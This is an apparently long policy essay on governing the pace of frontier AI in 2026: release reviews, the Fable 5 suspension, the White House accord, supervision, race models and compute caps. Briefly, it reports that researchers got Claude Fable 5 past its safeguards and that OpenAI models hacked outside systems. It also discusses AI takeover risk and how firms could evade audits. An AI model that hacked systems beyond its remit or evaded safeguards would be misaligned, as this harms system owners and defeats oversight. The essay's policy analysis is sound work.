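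The proposal has no legal force, so it does not bind anyone, including Anthropic. OpenAI had made a milder proposal eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a model. The plan would give the public more information about careless work but would not necessarily delay it, so the head start in the example would remain unless bad publicity drove customers away.

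### A voluntary review

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order required federal agencies to set up a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under the framework, developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners, and they can work with officials to choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks.

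The order created no power to refuse a release. The White House text says that nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". On paper, then, this is the fixed delay from the example, with no standard to meet, and developers may skip it.

Competition influenced the length of that delay. The White House first proposed 90 days, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. It postponed a May 21 signing ceremony over concerns that the order could make the United States less competitive, and the final version allowed 30 days. A government that sees itself in a race has the same reason as a company to shorten its safety checks.

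The framework was finished on August 1, but the White House did not publish it. Three days later, officials reviewed it with staff from leading AI companies. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported, citing people familiar with the policy, that the framework would focus on top American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic and exempt open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Open models were less capable than the best closed ones, so the exemption may matter little at first. If open models catch up, the exemption will favour the developers whose releases are hardest to reverse, since nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied.

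The review had some effect on releases even before the framework was ready. In June, Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to consider allowing up to 30 days for government access in their release schedules. At the end of that month, OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners at the government's request, and officials approved access case by case, according to the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called the result a system of "soft compliance". In her view, a company cannot really refuse once the White House decides that its model is a national security risk.

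The limited launch delayed OpenAI's sales to the wider public. The government had asked for restrictions on who could use the finished model, so the limited launch is not evidence that OpenAI trained its next model more slowly.

### Eighteen days in June

Ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration showed why a company might not want to refuse. On June 9, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Only a small group of trusted partners could use Mythos 5, to defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took their findings to the Treasury secretary.

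On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. On June 26 it regained permission to supply Mythos 5 to some American organizations, and on June 30 the government lifted the controls on both models.

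The legal basis was doubtful. Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its rules on "deemed exports", which treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as exporting it. It is unsettled whether those rules apply to someone who only sends questions to a model on an American server, since the software never leaves the country. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on June 23, arguing that the government had exceeded its authority.

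The order applied only to Anthropic. The company says the Amazon technique exposed no capability that weaker models lacked. The report included code demonstrating how to exploit one vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Anthropic also says it had doubled the number of people working on these safeguards in the month before the launch. If this is right, the government penalized a developer that had invested heavily in safety and left its rivals' models on sale, which is the opposite of what the test in the example does. Anthropic has an obvious interest in describing events this way, although it says researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that its safeguards were extremely strong.

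The shutdown cut off public access to both models for 18 days, equal to a fifth of a three-month lead, but there is little sign that it slowed research. The licence requirement applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, so the government had restricted the use of a model inside a company, perhaps unintentionally. But because the restriction depended on nationality rather than on how the model was used, Americans at Anthropic needed no licence to train its successor.

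The episode changed how Anthropic releases models. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also flags more harmless requests. It promised the government earlier access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with access to their safeguards. A review of up to 30 days before launch is easier to plan for than a sudden shutdown three days after it. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce".

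### The bill that one senator stopped

Warner tried to replace these arrangements with a law. On September 29 he sought the Senate's unanimous consent for his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, so a single objection could block it. Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The Senate never voted on the bill, so its failure is little evidence of how many senators would have supported it.

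Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes a bill that would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release, adopt safety plans, and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security. The 45-day requirement would have delayed careful and careless developers alike, so the bill would have rewarded care only if the board could hold back models that did not meet its standards.

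The size of the penalty also matters. Warner's July bill, summarized in PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), would have required developers to give the NSA a model's weights at least 21 days before release. Developers that didn't comply would have paid at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was about $10 billion, or $27 million a day. At the minimum rate, a company of that size could have released a model 30 days early for $3 million in fines, less than three hours' revenue. The government would have had to fine such a company far more than the minimum to change its decision.

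Cruz argued that Warner's bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much power, and said he would prefer a role for "independent judges". This is similar to one of Anthropic's options, in which an agency would need a court to impose a penalty. Cruz and Anthropic differ more on state laws. Cruz wanted federal standards to deal with the "patchwork" of state rules, while Anthropic opposes overriding state law unless the federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's strongest proposals. Cruz also described AI development as a race with China.

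Other senators had been negotiating a stronger measure. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, allowed the government to block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws. Those talks had stalled by the end of September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said he was still working on a bill about catastrophic risks with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Another Republican, Josh Hawley, called for mandatory testing before release.

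Without a new statute, developers were still free to decline the review, at least formally. On the day Cruz blocked the bill, Trump and technology executives signed a voluntary safety accord instead.

### Can approval make developers less careful?

Officials can use discretion for political ends, and Anthropic had reason to worry about this. In March, after the company sought limits on how the military could use its models, the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk, and a senior official called Amodei "a liar". Rasser accepts that an observer could reasonably suspect that personal animosity motivated the June order, but his case for a permanent review agency does not depend on this. Opponents fear that industry or politicians would capture such an agency, but Rasser replies that the existing system already lets one company's unverified claims about another determine what the government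 does.

His reply is persuasive about June, when officials had no agreed way to check Amazon's findings. It is less reassuring about the future, because a president could also pressure an agency. The protections Anthropic suggests, such as fixed grounds for action and quick access to a court, would matter more than whether the agency existed.

Arbitrary decisions also weaken the incentive to be careful. In the example, suppose that the careful developer fails its first test with probability *c*, and that failing delays it by the same 50 days. Being careful is then worthwhile only if *p* − *c* is above 60 percentage points. If officials fail the careful developer 30% of the time for reasons unrelated to safety, they have to catch careless work more than 90% of the time. When approval depends on good relations with the government, a developer may gain more from lobbying than from another month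 of safety work.

Secrecy has a similar effect, because developers cannot aim for a standard they have not seen. More than 25 organizations from the left and right asked the White House to publish its review framework, which it had shown only to selected companies. They complained that secrecy entrenches the biggest developers, since officials had largely excluded smaller and open-source companies from the preview (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). The framework was still secret on October 6, and two Democratic senators were asking how much influence industry had over it (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

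Uncertainty about a coming rule can also encourage haste. Suppose that a 30-day review will begin in a week and cover every model not yet on sale. A developer that is ready today can release at once. If it spends seven more days on safety work, it will also have to go through the review, so it will release 37 days later. Developers faced some uncertainty of this kind in late July 2026, when it was still unclear how the review would work, which models it would cover and whether it was truly voluntary (Hess, 2026, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*).

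In the known cases from that summer, companies acted cautiously rather than rushing. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to fewer customers than it otherwise would have, and Anthropic agreed to more testing before release. The government had just shown it could shut a model down after launch, which made a hasty release risky for both companies. To avoid a rush, a legislature could apply a new rule to every model whose training ended after a date already past, so that releasing a few days early would not avoid the review.

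Developers may also treat approval as permission to race. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that when Lutnick announced Fable 5 could return, he said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it. A company can use such a statement to reassure customers, and perhaps to argue in court that it took enough care. Anthropic's proposal addresses the legal part of this problem, since complying with the federal rules would not give a developer immunity, or even a presumption in its favour, under state law.

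The pass mark creates a harder problem. Suppose that 40 days of safety work is enough to pass, but a careful developer believes its model needs 60. It will release on day 80, while a rival that does only what the test requires will release on day 60. Above the pass mark, each extra day of safety work once again puts a developer a day further behind. Gan's model suggests that a racing developer would also put every resource it did not need for safety into capabilities. A test can therefore raise the least careful developer to a minimum, but it gives no developer a reason to do more. A minimum that is adequate for one generation of models may also be too low for the next.

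## Can supervision leave developers racing as hard as before?

A pass mark forces a careless developer to spend at least some time on safety before it can sell a model, but supervision may not. Auditors and resident inspectors can examine how a company develops AI while the company trains its next model as fast as it likes. Since September 2026, the main American response to the race has been this kind of supervision, which the companies accepted voluntarily. Whether it slows any of them depends on why they were racing.

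### What an inspector can change

Inspections can make a developer take fewer risks, because a developer that expects an inspector to find its weak safeguards has a reason to fix them. When a rival becomes safer, a careful developer has less reason to race. In the earlier worked example, halving the rival's risk was enough to make a month's delay worthwhile.

Inspectors can also change what rivals believe about each other. Suppose two developers must each decide whether to pause or build. Winning is worth 1, losing is worth −1, and a catastrophe is worth −9 to each of them. If both pause, each gets 0. If either builds, the probability of catastrophe is 15%. A developer whose rival pauses can expect −0.5 by building, which is worse than the 0 it would get by pausing. But if its rival builds, it can expect −1.35 by building and −2.2 by pausing. It therefore does better to pause only if it is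 at least 63% sure that its rival will.

If each developer sees a 50% chance that the other will pause, both build. If an inspector could truthfully raise that estimate to 80%, both would pause, even though no rule stopped them from building. This works only if the inspector tells each company something about the other and the danger is large. At a 5% risk of catastrophe, a developer that builds alone can expect a gain of 0.5, so assuring it that its rival has stopped would only make building more attractive.

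Inspectors' records of accidents, failed safeguards and the use of AI in research would also help lawmakers decide whether they need a stricter rule.

Supervision does not change the reward for being first. An audited company still wins customers by releasing a better model before its rivals do. This is why the White House accord has no effect on development speed in Gan's model.

### The accord of September 29

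Trump and the leaders of six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia.

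webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the text. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models commits to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well they are aligned, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
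2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. According to the text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. The text sets no penalties and does not limit how much compute a company uses, how soon it trains a new model, or how far it uses AI to improve AI.

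The outside auditor checks only whether the controls are "operating as intended". Because the company decides what it intends, weak controls could pass if they work as designed. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, similarly argues in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The auditor's findings go to the company's own directors, and none of the four layers obliges a company to show those findings to a rival, so the accord does little to create the trust that a mutual pause would need.

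The signatories disagreed about what they had achieved. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Amodei told journalists it was only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

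A company's internal checks may not be enough. On the same day, Basu notes, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Under the accord, a board committee should hear such warnings. That would help if the directors were willing to overrule executives during a race, but the accord gives them no new reason to.

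### What the law requires

Some binding rules exist. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using models internally, so the law covers internal use, which release approval tends to miss. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

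New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It has similar transparency duties but allows only 72 hours to report an incident, and its penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of such models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order a model off the market. Officials can therefore restrict releases as well as supervise developers, though developers do not need permission before releasing a model.

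These penalties give companies very different incentives to comply. At Anthropic's 2025 revenue of about $10 billion, the maximum Californian penalty equals about 53 minutes of sales, and the maximum European penalty about 11 days. Neither penalty changes what a company gains by finishing first, and a company can follow all three laws while devoting as much of its compute to capabilities as it wants.

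The United States has no equivalent federal statute. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies training large models to share their safety test results with the government. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes the order as the only binding federal regulation specifically aimed at frontier AI development. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed writing recent and pending state laws into federal law. Khan (2026) reports that the company calls this approach "reverse federalism".

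### Evaluators who work inside the company

Published reports contain what a company chose to write down. Embedded evaluators could check those reports against what the company is doing. They could see a dangerous experiment while it was running, or learn that researchers were using a new model before its safety tests were complete.

Anthropic has begun to admit such evaluators, and OpenAI has said it will. Unless a law requires them, either company can withdraw the invitation.

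Amodei draws a comparison with bank supervision. American regulators have long stationed examiners at the largest banks, where they can follow the business throughout the year. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) provides some of the best evidence on the effects of close supervision. The largest banks in each Federal Reserve district receive extra attention from supervisors, even when equally large banks in other districts do not, so the paper could compare similar banks under different levels of supervision. Those with more supervision held less risky loans and had steadier earnings, and their growth and profits were no lower.

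If AI companies responded to evaluators as the banks did to supervisors, they would become more careful without slowing down. But supervisors know much more about bad loans than anyone knows about controlling advanced AI, so an AI evaluator may find problems that nobody can fix quickly. A company that took those findings seriously would have to slow down.

After the 2008 financial crisis, the New York Federal Reserve asked the finance professor David Beim to examine its failures as a supervisor. His 2009 report found that its staff had become too deferential to the banks they oversaw. An evaluator of AI systems who depends on a developer for access, and perhaps hopes to work there one day, could feel the same pressure to defer. Unlike bank examiners, who represent an agency that can punish the bank, an invited evaluator can only report findings, so it matters a great deal whether those reports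 go to someone with the power to act.

### When rivals learn how close they are

Even accurate reports can make a race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams may take more risks when they know one another's capabilities. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, show that this result depends on the strong assumption that the slightest advantage in performance decides the race. In their model, better performance makes victory more likely but does not guarantee it.

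As in the older model, a competitor's performance is its capability minus its level of safety *s*, and the winner avoids disaster with probability *s*. A number *m* measures how decisive the race is. At *m* = 10, a performance advantage of 0.1 gives a competitor odds of about 2.7 to 1. If neither competitor places any value on the other's success, each one's best choice is

*s* = 1 / (*m* × the rival's chance of winning),

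or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. A competitor therefore takes more care when its rival is less likely to win.

With *m* = 10 and two equally capable competitors, each has a 50% chance of winning and chooses a safety level of *s* = 0.2, so the risk of disaster is 80%. If one leads in capability by 0.51, it wins 80% of the time and raises its safety to 0.5. The follower cuts its safety to 0.125, but it seldom wins, and the total risk falls to 58%. With a lead of 1.11, the leader chooses complete safety and still wins 90% of the time. The risk falls to 9%, all of it from the follower.

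Competitors can relax if they learn they are far apart in capability, but they cut corners if they learn they are close. Which effect is stronger depends on *m*, which measures how decisive the race is. Even close rivals gain less from cutting corners when the race is less decisive, so the risk between equals falls to 50% at *m* = 4 and disappears at *m* = 2. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than secrecy except when the race is highly decisive.

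The AI race at the end of 2026 may well be one of the exceptions. American developers are only a few months apart, and if AI research compounds, a small advantage could decide the outcome. But competitors choose their safety level only once, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, so they cannot respond when a rival slows down.

Supervisors can avoid much of the problem by limiting what they publish. An evaluator can confirm that a company's safeguards work, or that it has kept to an agreed limit, without revealing how capable its unreleased models are. Regulators could receive the details in confidence. This makes close rivals less likely to speed up in response, but the public and other companies have to trust the regulator's word.

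### When a weak standard lowers safety

A minimum safety standard can do harm, even though companies that are already safer can ignore it. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show how this can happen when two companies build a product in sequence. A generalist makes a general-purpose model, and a specialist adapts it, for a hospital or a law firm for instance, and sells the result. Both can improve the product's safety, and they share the revenue.

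In the paper's simplest case, rescaled here to give round numbers, each point of safety in the final product earns 1 in revenue, which the two companies split equally. Adding *x* points costs a company *x*²/40. Without a rule, each company adds 10 points, because the next point would cost more than the half-share it earns.

| Minimum standard | Generalist adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
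|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 20 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 16 for the final product | 0 | 16 | 16 | 8 | 1.6 |
| 20 for the generalist, 40 for the final product | 20 | 20 | 40 | 10 | 10 |

Suppose a law now requires the specialist's final product to have at least 16 points of safety. The generalist can stop working on safety, because the law will force the specialist to make up the difference. The generalist then earns 8, half of 16, at no cost, which is slightly more than the 7.5 it made before. Final safety falls from 20 to 16, and the specialist pays for all of the safety work.

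In this example, standards below 15 change nothing, those between 15 and 20 reduce safety, and those above 20 increase it, as long as the specialist stays in business. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in a broad class of similar cases, some weak standard reduces safety. This happens only when the standard is no higher than the level companies would have reached without it, and never when the law targets only the generalist.

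Both companies can earn more when strong standards apply to both, as the last row shows. Without those standards, each does too little because it receives only half the benefit of its own work. The law guarantees each company that the other will also contribute.

The generalist in this theoretical model is the frontier developer, so the danger is greatest for laws that regulate only the companies that use its AI models. The Californian, New York and European rules described above apply to the frontier developer directly. The theoretical model also has only one generalist, so it does not include a race between rival developers. Whether a developer would use the effort it saved on safety to go faster depends on whether safety and speed draw on the same staff and compute. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that they do, in which case a weak standard could raise speed as well as lower safety.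 The evidence for this effect is entirely theoretical so far.

### When penalties miss the companies that need them

Penalties can also fall on the wrong behaviour. *To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts, 2020) models developers who choose between a safe approach and an unsafe one. The unsafe approach is *v* times as fast, but has a probability *p* of ending in a disaster that destroys the developer's gains. Developers copy whichever approach seems to bring the larger gains.

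When the goal is near, the prize for reaching it outweighs everything else. Suppose *v* = 1.5 and payoffs are measured as the share of the prize earned per unit of time at normal speed. Two safe developers then each earn 0.5, and two unsafe ones each earn 0.75 × (1 − *p*). If an unsafe developer faces a safe one, the unsafe developer earns 1.5 × (1 − *p*) and its rival earns nothing.

- Both developers do better if both are safe whenever *p* is above 33%.
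- A developer that thinks its rival equally likely to be safe or unsafe can expect 0.25 from being safe and 1.125 × (1 − *p*) from being unsafe. It chooses safety only when *p* is above 78%.

Between 33% and 78%, developers choose the unsafe approach even though they would all gain from safety, so penalties help. Above 78%, they are careful without any penalty. Below 33%, penalties slow down work whose benefits, by this measure, exceed its risks.

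If the goal is distant, the prize matters less than steady income from intermediate products, so developers have more reason to be safe. Han and colleagues find that under some conditions a government would then do better to encourage risk-taking. A regulator would therefore need to know roughly how near the goal is, which is among the things AI developers and their critics disagree about most.

The 33% figure is not a sensible threshold for public policy because it reflects only the developers' own gains and losses, while a catastrophe from AI would harm billions of people who had no share in the prize. Counting those people would justify penalties at much lower risks. The model's account of incentives is more useful for policy. A fine that deters a company from cutting corners for ordinary profits may not deter the same company when it thinks it is months from a decisive victory.

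In a later paper, *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2022), Han, Lenaerts, Santos and Pereira study a way to regulate with less information. Developers may sign a binding agreement to act safely, and either other developers or an institution sanctions anyone who signs and then breaks it. Developers have a reason to sign when the danger is large enough for mutual safety to benefit them, and they can stay out when it is small. In every version of the short race that the paper considers, this approach gives better results than penalizing all risk-taking.

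The White House accord resembles the first half of that scheme. Six companies chose to sign, but nobody has promised to punish a company that violates it. Bad publicity might work as a punishment if outsiders learned of the violation, but under the accord, the people most likely to discover it report to the company's directors.

### A rush before the rule arrives

A rule can cause some of its harm before it takes effect. A developer that expects to have to slow down next year has a reason to do as much as possible this year. The incentive is strongest when the rule exempts earlier work or bases future limits on past activity. Suppose a government announces that each developer's compute may grow by no more than 20% a year from its level next January. A company that hurries to install 20% more compute by then will have a 20% higher limit in every later year.

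Researchers have measured this kind of rush in other industries. In *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, Lueck and Michael (2003) studied forest owners in North Carolina, who could lose the right to cut their trees if a protected woodpecker settled in them. Owners with land near known woodpecker colonies were more likely to cut their trees, and cut them younger. In *Anticipation and Environmental Regulation*, Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins (2018) found that American truck sales jumped just before stricter emission standards took effect in 2007 and slumped afterwards.

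Announcing a rule before enforcing it does not always cause a rush. The United States announced limits on sulphur pollution from power plants in 1990 and began to enforce them in 1995, which gave coal producers years to sell as much high-sulphur coal as they could. *Should We Be Worried about the Green Paradox?* (Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf, 2014) found that coal prices fell in that period, as the theory predicted, but found no evidence that power plants burned more high-sulphur coal. Existing regulations and market conditions seem to have prevented an increase.

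No one appears to have measured a rush of this kind among AI developers. The nearest test came in August 2025, when the European rules began to apply to new general-purpose models. Developers had two more years to comply for models already on the market by August 2. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on August 5, and OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7. If those companies had cared much about the extra time, they would probably have tried to launch a week earlier. This is weak evidence about stricter rules, because the European rules did not require developers to slow down and the Commission could not impose fines for another year.

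Supervision alone gives developers little reason to hurry, since an audit costs about the same whenever it happens. But they may hurry if they see supervision as the first step towards a limit on the pace of development. A legislature could reduce this temptation by basing any future limit on where developers stood at a date before it announced the rule. It would need reliable figures for that date, which supervisors could have been collecting.

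### Why supervision may have to come first

A government cannot enforce a limit on AI research without knowing how much compute each company uses, what the company uses it for, and when a new model begins to help build the next one. Most of this happens in private. Customers cannot tell, for example, whether Anthropic has waited 14 days before using a new model in its research, but an evaluator with access to its records could. The need for such records is part of the best reply to critics who dismiss audits because they do not slow anyone down.

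The *Pacing the Frontier* letter likewise asked that the tools for slowing down come before any slowdown. It had gathered more than 1,200 signatures, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Even proposals for much stricter limits depend on such tools. In its *Summary* (2026) of a proposed treaty to prevent superintelligence, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) pairs limits on computing clusters with a technical body that would track chips, verify their use and evaluate models.

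Banking again provides a precedent for limiting a single company. In 2018, the Federal Reserve responded to widespread abuses at Wells Fargo by forbidding the bank to grow beyond its size at the end of 2017 until it improved its management. The Fed lifted the cap in 2025. It could impose the cap and judge when to lift it because it already had supervisors, reliable accounts and legal authority.

AI supervisors would need all three, and the accord supplies at most a small part of the first two. An auditor hired to check that a model does not break into other computers has no particular reason to record how many chips the company uses to train its successor. Supervision also carries a political risk, because it could replace stronger measures when it should prepare for them. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that on the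 day of the signing the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. A later government that decides to regulate AI companies will be able to act much sooner if evaluators have already been recording compute and the use of AI in research.

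## How would a direct limit on the pace work?

To limit the speed of AI development, a government has to choose something that inspectors can measure. It could limit the compute a company uses for research, the models its researchers may use, the risk it takes on, or the capabilities of its models. Leicht (2026) argues in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that the debate over pacing is confused because nobody has settled what pacing means in practice. He expects policymakers to turn to a flawed version later unless somebody develops a workable one now.

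The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, has made some of the most detailed American proposals. In August, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, set out four options:

1. **A temporary pause.** Companies stop improving frontier models, including internal ones. One simple way to enforce this is to make them use all their compute to serve customers.
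2. **Minimum shares of compute.** Companies spend at least 70% of their compute on customers and 25% on published safety research, for example, which leaves at most 5% for capability research.
3. **Older models for research.** Companies may use a model for AI research only if it finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months.
4. **A ceiling on risk.** Outside assessors estimate the danger from each company's work, and the government sets a maximum, such as a 1% existential risk per month.

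The group would start with the pause, because it needs the least preparation, and later adopt either the minimum shares or the rule on older models. It considers a risk ceiling the ideal system but the hardest to run well. It spent less than a week on the proposals and calls them tentative.

### A cap on research compute

A cap would limit the computing time a company spends making its models more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) explains how an auditor could check it. The company would log every job its chips run. People and AI classifiers would sort the jobs into capability research and everything else, and a job that improves both safety and capabilities would count as capability research. An independent auditor would verify the totals, and the company would publish them.

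In Larsen and Dean's example, a company spends 64% of its compute on capability research and 19% on customers. After the government shifts compute away from research, research gets 19% and customers get 51%. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", the very rapid progress they expect once AI automates AI research, by a year. They think a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so they argue that governments should use the time to agree on something more durable.

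Cutting research compute slows progress, but by less than the size of the cut. The LessWrong post *how slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* estimates that a company with a tenth of the research compute would advance about six times more slowly, with a likely range of 3.5 to 8. Progress would be ten times slower at first, then partly recover as better algorithms got more out of each unit of compute. The post's equations imply that cutting compute by a factor of *k* slows progress by a factor of about *k*^0.78. Cutting research from 64% of compute to 15% would make progress about three times slower.

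If a company limited to 15% cheated by disguising another 5% as work for customers, it would have a third more research compute and, by the same formula, advance about 25% faster. In a year it would gain three months on a rival that kept to the limit, which could be one American developer's whole lead over another.

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) describes two ways to cheat. A company can mislead auditors about what its known chips are doing, or use chips the auditors don't know about. Auditors therefore need a complete inventory of the company's chips as well as its logs. Under the minimum-shares option, they would check that the company published nearly all the code and results from the compute it counts as safety research, so they wouldn't have to make the difficult judgment of whether it really is. A company that disguised capability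 research as safety work would have to give its discoveries to its rivals.

A cap on capability research reduces what a racing company gives up by doing safety research. Without a cap, any chip used for safety research could have been used to improve the next model. Once a company has used up its allowance for capability research, it can't use its remaining chips that way, so using them for safety research means giving up only the revenue from serving more customers. Even under the cap, though, the company gains by releasing a model a day earlier.

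If the cap is a percentage, a company can also race by buying chips, since doubling its chips doubles its allowance. A fixed cap would prevent this. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, suggests one possible limit, 10% of compute spending at the end of 2026. The essay *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* proposes adding a progressive tax below a fixed cap, and a limit on individual training runs in case companies evade the cap. A tax makes speed more expensive but doesn't prohibit it, so a company that expected a decisive advantage from winning might pay it.

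### Amodei's five principles and the waiting period

In his November essay, Amodei outlines a federal law with five principles:

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outside organisations test frontier models.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer admits them.
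4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** New models have to wait before they can help to build their successors.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** The law also governs how fast capabilities advance more generally.

Amodei also wants the government to be able to block internal training and use, as well as releases, if the risk to the public is unacceptable. His June proposal was ambiguous about this.

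The speed limit is meant to prevent what Amodei calls "full RSI", in which AI models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. Lifland (2026) quotes the proposed rule in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*: a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities could not help to improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could make the wait much longer. Anthropic's own wait is 14 days. Reuters reports that Amodei says the company may lengthen it.

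Lifland estimates how much time each measure would gain. His figures for the waiting periods assume that a wait applies to every improvement in a model, however small. All the figures are medians, and those in the first two rows have wide ranges around them.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
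| Wait of 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining | 2 to 3 days (for "dangerous capabilities" generally) | not estimated separately |

The six-week delay gains little because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime, although Lifland thinks his model slightly underestimates the delay's effect. By his figures, the restraint that Amodei called "very substantial" slows dangerous capabilities much less than keeping to the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress would.

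To enforce a wait, evaluators need to know when each model finished training and which model did each piece of research. Even the finish date may be disputed, since developers keep training models after the first version is ready. A company could also avoid the wait by dividing a large advance into small ones, none of which counts as "significantly greater". Or its researchers could use a rival's new model, or their own company's through a customer's account, and bring the results back.

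A longer wait slows development more but also makes cheating more rewarding. If a new model doubled the pace of research, a company that secretly ignored a 90-day wait would do 180 days' work in that time and gain three months on its rivals. Ignoring a 14-day wait would gain it only two weeks.

Under this rule, a developer that finishes training a day earlier can still use its model for research a day earlier, so speed keeps some of its value. But each developer could spend up to 90 days testing a new model for safety before using it in research, without falling behind rivals that obeyed the same rule. Release approval alone would not give developers this time, because they could still use new models internally without waiting.

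### A ceiling on estimated risk

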